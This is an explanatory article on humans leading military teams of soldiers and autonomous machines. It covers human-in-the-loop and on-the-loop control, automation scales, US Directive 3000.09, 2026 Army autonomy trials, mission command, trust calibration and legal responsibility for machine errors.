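# The human as leader of military teams of people and machines

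## Where people stand in the control of military machines

In military human-machine teaming, soldiers and machines work on one mission under a human leader. The machines are mostly drones, driverless vehicles and gun turrets, along with the software that plans and steers for them. A mixed team has several people and one or more of these machines. The term applies whether the machines are teammates or tools, which researchers dispute. The leader sets the team's aims, assigns and corrects its work, and answers for the result. What the machines can do without a person's approval determines how much there is to correct and how much time the leader has to do it.

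### In, on and out of the loop

An air-defence battery, for example, has a radar, some launchers and a control station with a crew. The radar picks up a drone heading for the base, and the battery's computer classifies the drone as hostile.

If the operator is *in the loop*, the computer may find the target, rank it and aim the launcher, but the battery cannot fire until the operator approves the shot. If the operator is *on the loop*, the battery fires by itself while the operator watches and can stop or redirect it. If people are *out of the loop*, nobody is watching. The crew switched the battery on, perhaps after marking a zone on a map, and it fires at whatever enters the zone and fits the criteria.

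Approval and veto differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, though they can look much the same on a control panel. An operator in the loop must approve each shot, so an attacking drone gets through if the operator freezes. When the operator is on the loop and can only veto, the missile launches unless they intervene, even if the target is a friendly helicopter. Which default is safer depends on which mistake would be worse in the situation.

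An operator who is on the loop according to the manual can be out of it in practice when there is too little time to intervene. In an invented example, a rocket travels at 600 metres a second and the radar first detects it six kilometres away. The crew has ten seconds, which is enough to approve or refuse an interception. If twenty rockets arrive together, the crew has half a second for each. It cannot approve the interceptions one by one, and vetoing them one by one is hardly easier. The military case for letting some defences fire by themselves rests on calculations like this.

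### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Someone who drives a robot by remote control steers it continuously, usually through a camera. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and makes occasional corrections while the machine handles the continuous control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea for machines under water and in space, where signals arrive too late for anyone to steer by joystick. He divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from what happened.

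For the air-defence battery, planning and teaching mean choosing the zone and entering the criteria for a hostile track. Both happen before the raid, so the officer in charge has already made many of the important decisions by the time the crew is watching the screen. If the zone was badly drawn, it is hard to correct the mistake at that point by vetoing engagements.

In 1978 Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank published a ten-step scale of automation, in a report on undersea robots. In the shortened form that later researchers mostly use, it runs:

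1. The person does everything and the computer offers no help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
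10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The battery that waits for approval is at step 5, and the battery that fires unless the operator stops it is at step 6. At step 7, the operator learns of a shot only after the missile has left and can prevent only the next one. Unlike the three loop positions, this finer scale shows that a person can lose information as well as authority.

The scale also has an obvious defect because a machine does several things at once and can be at a different level for each. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by splitting the work into four functions (sensing, analysis, decision and action) and giving each its own level. In the battery that waits for approval, sensing is highly automated because the radar searches the sky unaided. Analysis is too, because the computer sorts the tracks into aircraft, missiles and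 drones. Only the decision requires the operator. Once the operator approves, the launcher turns and fires automatically.

So "in the loop" describes one function out of four. The operator who approves a shot relies on sensing and analysis that the machine has already done. If the computer has mistaken an airliner for a missile and the operator has no other source of information, requiring approval does little to prevent the mistaken shot.

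People can likewise control navigation and firing to different degrees. Project Sandhills 2.0, a US Army trial of August 2026, included pickup trucks with self-driving equipment. Allums (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*, the Army's own account, described soldiers who built digital routes and sent the trucks to drive them. One truck carried an anti-drone shotgun turret that tracked its targets by sound and camera but had a "human-authorized effector", meaning that the gun needed a person's authorisation. The trade reporter Cal Biesecker, in *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*, called the same weapon an "autonomous shotgun system". Both labels are defensible, since his fits the tracking and the Army's fits the firing. Allums does not specify whether a soldier authorised each shot, and so was in the loop, or cleared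 the gun to fire for a period, and so was on the loop.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains the main American rules on such weapons. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate".

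A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. The military services must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and carry out a legal review. They must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment.

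The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made this point about the 2012 version, which also did not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version changed neither point. An officer exercises judgment over the use of force not only by approving a shot but also by deciding where a battery stands, what it may engage and when it must be off. Under the directive, reviewers of a new weapon must look for this judgment in planning as well as in use.

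The directive's own categories match the loop positions only roughly:

| Position of the operator | Nearest category in the directive | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous: engages only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Includes homing missiles that nobody may be able to recall after launch |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous: selects and engages targets, but an operator can step in and end the engagement | Assumes that the operator can act before unacceptable damage occurs |
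| Out of the loop | Autonomous: selects and engages targets without further operator input | The category also includes the supervised weapons |

A weapon's category determines who must approve it. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and three before fielding. The supervised battery is exempt if it defends a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks and engages only equipment, not people. Without an operator, the same battery needs both rounds of approval, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives them for urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, such as driverless supply trucks.

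In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to account for advances in AI, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, gives the deadline as 90 days, which would have run out in early September. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text since, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

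In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to strike, but did not release it. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the document, and their story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a passage about a future shift from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is close to a move from in the loop to on the loop. The revision also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may accurately describe present practice, but the directive does not require it.

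### What exists in late 2026

News about military robots tends to mix up the robots armies use with those they are only trying out. The directive's definition of fielding helps separate the two, because it covers only weapons in operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

Ukraine's ground robots haul supplies and evacuate the wounded under fire, and Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) adds trench assaults and scouting to the jobs of uncrewed machines in that war. But most of the ground robots are remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to the retired soldiers Dave Rowland and Brian Hester in an analysis for the Modern War Institute, which Military Times summarised. A remotely driven cart keeps its driver out of danger but still busy for the whole trip. Ukraine's experience is therefore strong evidence for sending machines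 where people would die, but so far only weak evidence about one person leading many machines.

Some fielded weapons have more autonomy, mostly older defensive ones such as the Patriot missile system, which has an automatic firing mode and shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Project Sandhills does not pass. It concerns breaching, which means opening a lane through mines and obstacles, and engineers often have to do this under fire and on foot. Biesecker dates the effort to late 2022. The 20th Engineer Brigade ran the latest round at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from August 17 to 28, 2026. (The "2.0" does not indicate the order of the rounds. BizFayetteville's *Transforming Warfare* (2024) reports that the Army held a "Sandhills Project 3.0" in July 2024.) Small drones photographed the ground, and software searched the images for hidden mines. A self-driving truck brought up a line charge,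 a long explosive that a rocket throws across the obstacle. More drones flew out of a container to scout and to suppress the defenders, while the shotgun turret guarded the trucks against enemy drones.

The brigade's operations officer for the project told Allums that this was a "fight-tonight" capability, but the rest of the reporting suggests it is still being tested. Axios called it an ongoing experiment and found contractors working beside the soldiers on the range, and Biesecker reported that further assessments were due before an exercise in the autumn. A related programme is at an even earlier stage. Military Times reported that in July the Army picked four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under fire, with an assessment to follow in early 2027.

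In a September 2026 Army Research Laboratory study, also summarized by Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a simulated formation of one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared supply of small drones against an enemy force controlled by people. The soldiers adapted quickly, and the workload they reported stayed stable as the missions grew more complex. This is encouraging for anyone worried that such teams will overwhelm their leaders, but the study tested only one formation under set conditions, without real radio jamming.

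On October 1, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM) and told the Army's buyers to prioritize several kinds of autonomous systems for fielding by fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Twelve days later, the acting chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, carried out the order largely by renaming a command the Army had activated in February, according to Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army's FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command*. A three-star general will lead FASCOM.

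FASCOM's work is development and testing; it does not lead robots in battle. Its first projects, all of them trials, include an autonomous artillery battery, an armoured reconnaissance company, a breaching company, and helicopters whose pilots direct the sensors of drones. FASCOM is separate from the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned four-star headquarters for all the services, which the Pentagon wants in place by October 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not support the plan.

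While it was planning these units, the Army closed its 600-member Unmanned Assault Battalion in Europe, which it had launched less than a year before to learn how a drone formation might fight. Members of Congress from both parties objected. According to Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026), Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting Army commander in Europe and Africa, said Ukraine and Russia have built whole brigades and forces of unmanned systems. He said the US Army prefers to spread the machines and the learning across all its units, down to attack drones for the squad. If the Army keeps to this approach, many of its team leaders will be ordinary sergeants and lieutenants who also have a squad or platoon to run and did not join to work with robots.

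## What it means to lead a team of people and machines

### Leader, operator, supervisor, commander

A lieutenant whose engineer platoon has to open a lane through a minefield might have thirty soldiers and equipment like that in the Fort Bragg trials, such as two self-driving trucks, several small drones and an anti-drone turret. When she steers one drone by hand to look behind a wall, she is an *operator*, someone who controls a single machine. When she watches the trucks drive their route, ready to stop them, she is a *supervisor*. She is the team leader the whole time, because she decided what the soldiers and machines are there to do and will have to explain how it went.

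In the strict sense, a *commander* holds legal authority over a force, including the power to discipline its members. In the US Army that power normally begins with the officer in charge of a company, usually a captain, so a lieutenant leads her platoon without being its commander. If the captain comes forward and runs the breach himself, he may do all four jobs within a minute.

The jobs can also fall to different people. A contractor in a trailer may be the only one who can see what the trucks' software is doing, but he has no authority over the soldiers walking beside the trucks. The sergeant on the ground has that authority but may have no way to stop a truck. Before the mission starts, the leader needs to know who can stop the trucks and who can stop the soldiers.

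Most researchers agree that a person should be in charge. The U.S. National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* gives two reasons. People are legally and morally accountable for what they do, and they perform better when closely engaged in a task. The National Academies committee was less sure of the common assumption that mixed teams will outperform people or machines working alone. It judged that they will do so only if the people can predict what the machine will do, trust it to the right degree, use its output to make accurate decisions, and control it in time.

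### The leader's functions

The lieutenant starts by giving her soldiers a purpose, which is to get the battalion through the lane by dawn. They can use it to decide what to do when something unexpected happens. A driverless truck gets a route, a speed and a list of places to avoid. If the attack is postponed a day, the soldiers can slow down as soon as they hear about it, but the truck continues on its original settings until somebody changes them.

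Then she assigns the work. A common rule is to give people and machines the tasks each does best. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, found this rule in a British concept note on human-machine teaming and connected it to lists of human and machine strengths that engineers have used for decades. Critics of these lists point out that giving a task to a machine removes old weaknesses but also creates new ones. If software searches the drone images for mines, somebody has to monitor it, and people are bad at staying alert to something that rarely fails.

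The leader also has to ask what kind of trust a task needs. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) uses Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between trust in performance, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system may hit enemy vehicles every time but take no account of the civilians standing next to them. A system that strikes less reliably may deserve more trust if it does so because a safeguard stops it from firing near civilians. Trust also depends on the mission. In Wood's example, a regular army at war may find a lethal drone trustworthy, while a peacekeeping force may find the same drone useless or worse.

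People take on work that nobody gave them. According to the National Academies, studies of tactical teams in training found that the most successful ones communicated clearly, helped each other, and noticed when extra tasks were necessary and started them. A driverless truck that reaches its position early, by contrast, stays idle unless somebody has planned a second task for it.

Keeping a shared picture means making sure that everyone who needs a piece of information has it. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on the big shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he phoned to check, which is an aide's job. The lieutenant can check that her soldiers have information by asking for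 a readback or looking at their faces, but with a truck she depends on whatever its designers chose to show her.

Correcting a machine also depends on its design. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name two properties that engineers must build in from the start: observability, which lets people see what a machine is doing and will do next, and directability, which lets them redirect it smoothly when they see a need. A truck that shows its planned route on a screen but accepts a new one only after a full stop and a restart is observable but barely directable.

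A soldier can usually apply a correction to similar cases, and can also say that the correction is wrong. If the lieutenant tells a driver to keep away from the soft ground by the ditch, he will probably avoid soft ground elsewhere too. If she marks the ditch on the truck's map, the truck avoids that ditch, but whether it avoids other ditches depends on how its software uses the mark.

The same difference appears when she tries to develop the team over months. Soldiers improve with practice, advice and responsibility, but she cannot coach a truck this way. She can learn how it behaves, report its faults and wait for the manufacturer to update its software. Klein and colleagues observe that members of skilled teams become predictable to each other through long experience of working together, and that organisations with high turnover compensate with fixed procedures. A software update can have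 the same effect as turnover, because both trucks may brake differently afterwards and the platoon has to check again what it learned about them.

The last function is answering for the outcome, and here the machine takes over none of her work.

### Mission command and the literal machine

The US Army teaches its leaders to state what they want to achieve and why, and to leave the method to subordinates. It calls this *mission command*. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) lists its principles as competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission-type orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The idea is that plans fail quickly in combat, and a subordinate who knows the purpose can make a new plan without waiting for permission.

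Suppose a captain orders a sergeant to secure a bridge so that the battalion can cross before dawn. The sergeant finds the bridge destroyed and looks for a ford, because the bridge mattered only as a way across. She rejects the first ford she finds because the track to it runs through a refugee camp. She knows to avoid the camp even though the order did not mention it.

If ordered to secure the bridge, a robotic vehicle that cannot infer unstated intent will drive to the ruins and secure them. The captain can do better by stating the purpose in a form the machine can use, for instance that the battalion needs a crossing within three kilometres that can carry its vehicles by 0500. The machine can then find the ford, but it will take the track through the camp unless someone has told it to keep away from civilians and it can recognise a camp with its sensors.

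So the captain has to think of the refugees in advance, along with everything else a sensible sergeant would have handled on the spot. He can add limits to the order, but each one brings it closer to the detailed instructions that mission command is meant to avoid. He will also miss some necessary limits, because he cannot foresee everything.

Jensen and Kwon think that a soldier could express intent to a swarm of machines if the soldier and the algorithm had common reference points. The soldier would state the objective, the wider purpose, the limits and the preferences, and the machine might reply with an estimate of whether the mission is feasible. Human officers get their reference points from map exercises, old battles and rehearsals. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record such material as data so that machines can use it too. They do not report a test of this proposal. It seems best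 suited to situations that resemble the recorded ones, while the sergeant's judgment was most useful in situations the order no longer covered.

Language models have narrowed the gap. They can follow loosely worded instructions and often infer the purpose behind them, which the software of 2004 could not do. But the inference can be wrong, and the captain has less basis for judging it than he would with a sergeant he has known for a year.

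Initiative would be a second difficulty even if the machine were cleverer. The Army praises a sergeant who departs from an order to achieve its purpose. A machine that departs from its order may be doing the same thing or malfunctioning, and the two can look identical from a distance. Klein and colleagues find it ironic that making machines more adaptable can make them less predictable. The leader therefore gives up some adaptability so that soldiers can safely walk beside the machine.

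The practical approach for the lieutenant is probably to give the intent to people and let them turn it into instructions for the machines. The sergeant in charge of the trucks hears why the lane matters and changes the routes when the situation changes. This preserves mission command but takes up the sergeant's time.

### Is it a team?

The dispute over whether machines are teammates or tools affects what engineers build and what leaders expect of them.

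Klein and colleagues began with how people work together. They found four requirements: an agreement to pursue the work jointly, which they called the Basic Compact, plus being predictable to each other, being open to redirection by each other, and maintaining common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that let people understand short messages. From these they derived ten challenges for a machine that is to count as a team player. It must be able to:

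1. keep to a Basic Compact, including a warning when it can no longer do its part;
2. model what the others intend and whether they are in trouble;
3. be predictable, and predict others;
4. accept direction;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
6. interpret other members' signals;
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
8. plan jointly, treating plans as open to revision;
9. help direct attention to what matters, without flooding people with messages;
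10. keep down the effort that coordination costs everyone.

A truck that displays its route and obeys a stop command meets part of the fourth and fifth requirements. The first is much harder. On a good team, a soldier who is about to give out tells someone, but a machine can warn only of failures its designers enabled it to detect. Klein and colleagues wrote that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into such a compact. They suggested that machines might one day join teams as a young child or a novice does, taking words literally and missing nuance. Their list is more a description of what machines lack than a claim that they are teammates.

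Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, wants people to stop comparing machines to teammates. His *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called for talking less about intelligent autonomous teammates and more about powerful tools and remotely operated devices. His framework treats human control and automation as two separate scales, so a machine can have a high level of both. The National Academies quote a later article in which he asks whether the promise of a perfect teammate will leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". According to the review *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), he also thinks the metaphor leads designers to imitate people instead of using what computers are unusually good at.

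The National Academies name Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass among others who made similar points. Groom and Nass argued that robots, without humanlike mental models or a sense of self, might prove untrustworthy, and that people would reject them from their teams. The committee also lists Klein and Woods, for a 2005 article, so the two camps overlap.

The committee agreed that current systems fall well short of good teammates but still defended the word. It noted that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals, so a team need not be all human, and that calling something a team does not make its members equal in ability, responsibility or authority. In its view, a team is defined by interdependence. A soldier relies on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but none of these has its own role in the task. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people, search dogs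 and drones each did work that the others needed, and nobody required the drones to search the way a person would. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* makes a related reply to Shneiderman, arguing that he confuses a machine that works as a teammate *of* humans with one that resembles a *human* teammate.

Little of what armies call teaming meets a stricter standard. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) places relationships between people and machines on a line from tool to teammate. In one example, an operator flies a drone with image-recognition software and passes a target to the artillery. This fits the British defence ministry's description of human-machine teaming, but the drone shares no understanding with its operator and cannot take over or hand back tasks as the fight changes. The paper puts Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects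 in surveillance footage, near the tool end. Uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a piloted jet are closer to the teammate end but still short of a team. A human-factors specialist interviewed for the paper thought it fruitless to hold machines to the standard of human teams, since they are so different from people. The paper itself says that the term has no meaning if every use of a machine counts as a team.

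Wood proposes a middle position, which is to treat soldiers who use autonomous systems like the handlers of military dogs. A handler does not control each movement and cannot read the dog's mind, but knows its abilities and limits, and everyone knows who is responsible for it. Wood admits that the comparison is imperfect and sees it as a starting point from which people might later come to treat machines as real collaborators. The comparison works best when one person works with one machine over a long period, and is less useful when one lieutenant has eight drones, some of them recent replacements for drones that crashed.

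Each view would change how the lieutenant's platoon works with its trucks. If the trucks are tools, the manufacturer should give her clear controls and soldiers should learn to operate them. If they are teammates, the manufacturer should build trucks that explain their plans and warn of trouble, and the platoon should train with them as a unit. Wood's view suggests assigning each truck to a named soldier who works with it regularly and can say when it is unfit for a job.

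Some civilian evidence suggests that the teammate view can weaken accountability. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), an interview study of designers and software developers, found that people hesitated when they treated language models as teammates, partly because it became unclear who owned an error. One researcher said that once the model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Participants found the framing helpful for brainstorming and early designs, as long as the final judgment clearly stayed with a person. An interview study cannot show how often this happens, and a platoon has a chain of command that a design office lacks. Still, the finding supports separating coordination from responsibility, which the argument tends to mix up. The lieutenant should assign responsibility as if the trucks were tools, even though they may coordinate like teammates.

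### The soldiers in the team

Machines change the soldiers' work even when they do not take it over. Someone has to charge batteries, clear mud from a camera and pull a truck out of a ditch. The lieutenant has to decide whether to send two people into the open to recover a stuck truck. One reason to use machines is to keep people out of danger, and ordering a recovery under fire would defeat that purpose.

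The lieutenant can also lose the human part of her team through inattention. The National Academies note that people who report separately to a superior and get individual orders are not a team. Mixed units could easily drift towards this. If each soldier watches a different machine's screen and talks only to her, the soldiers stop helping each other, and she becomes the only person who knows what all of them are doing.

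Soldiers also provide a check that a machine may not. They have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, and they can tell their leader when a lawful plan is stupid. A machine will refuse only what its design or training has led it to refuse. As machines take over more of the work, fewer people can object, so the leader has more reason to ask those who remain what they think.

Whether soldiers answer their leader honestly depends on how she treated them the last time. This matters most when a soldier's report differs from a machine's output.

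### When a soldier contradicts a machine

The software has searched the drone images of the lane and found no mines, but a sapper, a soldier trained to find and clear mines, has looked through binoculars and says the earth near the far end seems disturbed. The lieutenant has to decide whether to send the trucks through now or accept a delay.

She could follow a rule such as "trust the software" or "trust the soldier", but either would throw away half of what she knows. It is better to ask how often each would give this report if the lane were mined and if it were clean. The following numbers are invented. Before any report, one lane in five like this one has mines, so the odds are 1 to 4. The software reports "clear" for 10% of mined lanes and 95% of clean ones. The sapper reports disturbed earth in 70% of mined lanes and 20% of clean ones, since animals and shellfire disturb the ground too.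 If the two make their mistakes independently, the odds that the lane is mined are:

(1/4) × (0.10/0.95) × (0.70/0.20) ≈ 0.092

That is a probability of about 8%, so the software is probably right. But suppose the sapper adds that it rained in the night, and the lieutenant knows that the software misses 60% of mined lanes on wet ground. If the other figures stay the same, the odds rise to about 0.55 and the probability to 36%. She is now using the software's reliability on wet ground instead of its average reliability. This is an example of *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a machine as far as it is reliable in the situation at hand.

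Her decision depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on the probability of a mine. If another look would show whether there is a mine, sending the trucks at once makes sense in the dry case only if hitting one would be less than about 12 times as bad as the delay. In the wet case, the limit is just under 3 times. A ten-minute delay in a quiet sector does almost no harm, so she should send the drone back at a lower height. If enemy artillery is already falling around the platoon, the delay may kill more people than the mine would, particularly if the first truck through is empty.

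No lieutenant will do this arithmetic in the field, but she can ask the questions it depends on: exactly what the sapper saw and from where, whether the software has had trouble on similar ground, and whether someone can look at the image it marked as clear. The sapper can describe what made him suspicious. The software may provide only an image and a score, although the image can help if a trained person examines it.

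She should also find out whether the sapper had seen the screen before he spoke. People tend to defer to a machine's output (*automation bias*), and Bode notes that this tendency grows under the pressure and stress typical of war. A soldier who has just seen "clear" on the screen may dismiss his own observation. If he disagrees with the screen after seeing it, his report probably deserves more weight. Ideally, she hears his report before showing him the screen.

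If she sends the trucks through without explaining why and nothing explodes, he may keep his next suspicion to himself, a risk she doesn't run when she overrules the software. She can reduce that risk by telling him the reason for her decision. Siding with him out of loyalty would also be a mistake, because it would teach the platoon to ignore the software even on ground where it detects threats better than they do.

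### Who answers for the result

If the machine was wrong and people died, the rule of *command responsibility* seems to fit. Under this rule, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, applies it to military commanders who had effective control over the forces and whose failure to control them properly led to the crimes. It also requires that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crimes or were about to, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or stop the crimes or to report them for prosecution. The treaty also covers people who effectively act as commanders, so a lieutenant is not exempt merely because the Army reserves the title of commander for her captain. The United States has not joined the court, but American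 law on war crimes contains a similar rule.

This rule does not work for machines, because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, which the law does not recognise in a gun turret. If the turret fires on a medical helicopter and kills people, it has committed no crime for which its commander could share the guilt. Alessandra Spadaro states this conclusion in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*, which Rickli and colleagues cite among arguments against describing machines in human terms.

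Punishing the turret fails for a related reason. A court can imprison a soldier, and the prospect of prison may deter others. The Army should switch the turret off, rewrite its software or scrap it if it is dangerous, but this would not punish the turret, which has no liberty or reputation to lose, and is unlikely to satisfy the families of the dead.

The leader can still be liable for her own acts. If she places the turret beside an airfield knowing that it cannot tell medical helicopters from drones, and intends or accepts the result, she is using it like any other weapon. If a sergeant does this and the leader knowingly lets it happen, command responsibility applies as usual, because the sergeant is a person. The hard case, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*, is a death that nobody intended or clearly foresaw.

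Some writers deny that the machine creates the gap. Wood assigns responsibility to the handler. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, blames deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. It warns that layers of scores and procedures can become a "moral car wash" that leaves leaders feeling that the violence was technically authorised and not really theirs. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, argues that the problem is deeper, because the laws of war assume that an attacker can state the facts that made a target legitimate, and a deep-learning system gives a score without a chain of reasons. Institutions can partly address this by forbidding attacks based on a score alone, but the objection remains strong where no other information is available in time.

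Leaders and operators may also get too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the front of a car, which folds in a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its builders. An operator with a veto is badly exposed in a raid where the crew has half a second per rocket, because investigators who read only the manual will see that he had the power to stop the shot and conclude that he should have used it.

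Bode warns that a person placed at the end of such a process may be there mostly for reassurance. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, find the same weakness in current military oversight. It meets the human-in-the-loop requirement on paper, but automation bias, opaque software and political pressure undermine it. A NATO working group, summarised by the National Academies, lists five conditions for meaningful control that could help an inquiry tell real control from nominal control. The person needs freedom to choose, a way to affect the machine, enough time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the machine and its surroundings will do. The operator with half a second does not have enough time, and may not meet the other conditions either.

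Experiments give Elish's idea partial support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, and judged how responsible one human member was. The other member was either a person or an AI, and the story did not indicate who was at fault. Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI. This held even when they imagined being that human, although people usually shift blame away from themselves. The results suggest that the difference arose because participants saw the AI as less free to act than a person.

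Decisions about bank loans differ greatly from decisions in a minefield, nobody in the stories held military rank, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. The studies also compared an AI partner with a human one, so they do not show whether people would blame a soldier less for the failure of a "tool" than for the failure of a "teammate". Earlier experiments discussed by Nyilasy and colleagues found that people readily blame an algorithm when they judge it separately. The new studies give a reason to expect that, when a mixed team fails and the cause is unclear, people will suspect the human members more than the machines before anyone has examined the evidence.

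In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro (2026) wants the people who make earlier decisions to share responsibility. He distrusts last-moment human overrides and holds that the most important decisions come before them. He imagines a war zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, but most white vans are harmless. Any system for deciding which vans to attack must accept missing some attackers or killing some civilians, and somebody chooses the balance before the first van appears. If a leader in the field inherits that choice, it is unfair for her to answer for it alone.

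Military justice already distinguishes between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply the same distinctions to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a system. A soldier who honestly misreads an ambiguous van is judged differently from one who fires recklessly. Likewise, an engineer who followed sound procedures would be judged differently from one who ignored a known fault, and a procurement officer who investigated a product differently from one who just signed for it.

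This is fairer than placing all the blame on the last person to touch the controls, but it would take more new law than Santoro suggests. Military justice does not ordinarily apply to a contractor's civilian engineers. American courts also shield manufacturers from many lawsuits when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of the dangers it knew about. Negligence by people working in an office is rarely a war crime, so even when people died, the penalties would mostly be lost contracts and lost jobs.

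A graded system could also leave nobody answering for much. If the engineer, the tester, the buyer and the lieutenant all followed their procedures and the turret still shot down the helicopter, each has made at most an honest mistake. That verdict may be fair to each of them, but it leaves the victims' families with only the state to hold responsible, and it gives every office a motive to write procedures that are easy to follow. The DKI APCSS warning about procedures as moral insulation applies here. One safeguard would be to name, before a system enters service, a senior official who answers for it as a whole even if no individual was negligent.

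Judging how much blame each person deserves also requires evidence of who decided what. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends that operators, commanders and legal advisers document their decisions throughout a system's life, in a form that outsiders can review. The most useful entries for the lieutenant would be those made before she first saw the turret, such as those recording who set its firing threshold and what the tests had revealed about helicopters. Without them, an inquiry will have little evidence beyond her radio log.

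## Giving tasks to machines

The sergeant in charge of the platoon's machines knows why the lieutenant wants the lane open by dawn, but a drone's software cannot use that reason until he turns it into an order. Suppose she wants a drone to watch a village east of the lane because an enemy team could hide there before attacking the trucks. The sergeant could fly the drone himself, give it points to fly to, select a stored manoeuvre, or set it a goal. If several drones share several jobs, he may also be able to change the criteria their planning software uses to choose a plan.

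### From steering to goals

When the sergeant steers the drone, he specifies every turn and climb, and the drone only makes the small motor adjustments that keep it level. His commands don't cover what it should do once he stops steering, so if he looks up to answer the lieutenant, or the enemy jams the radio, the drone does whatever its designers chose for that case, such as hovering or flying home.

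*Waypoints* are points on a map that the machine visits in order. They were already routine in 2011, when *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, described operators who click on a place and let the onboard software control the vehicle. The sergeant no longer needs a pilot's skills, but his order tells the drone only where to go, not what to do there, so it may reach the village and hover with its camera pointing at a wall. A simple drone will also fly into a hill if he marks a point on each side of it and forgets to set the altitude.

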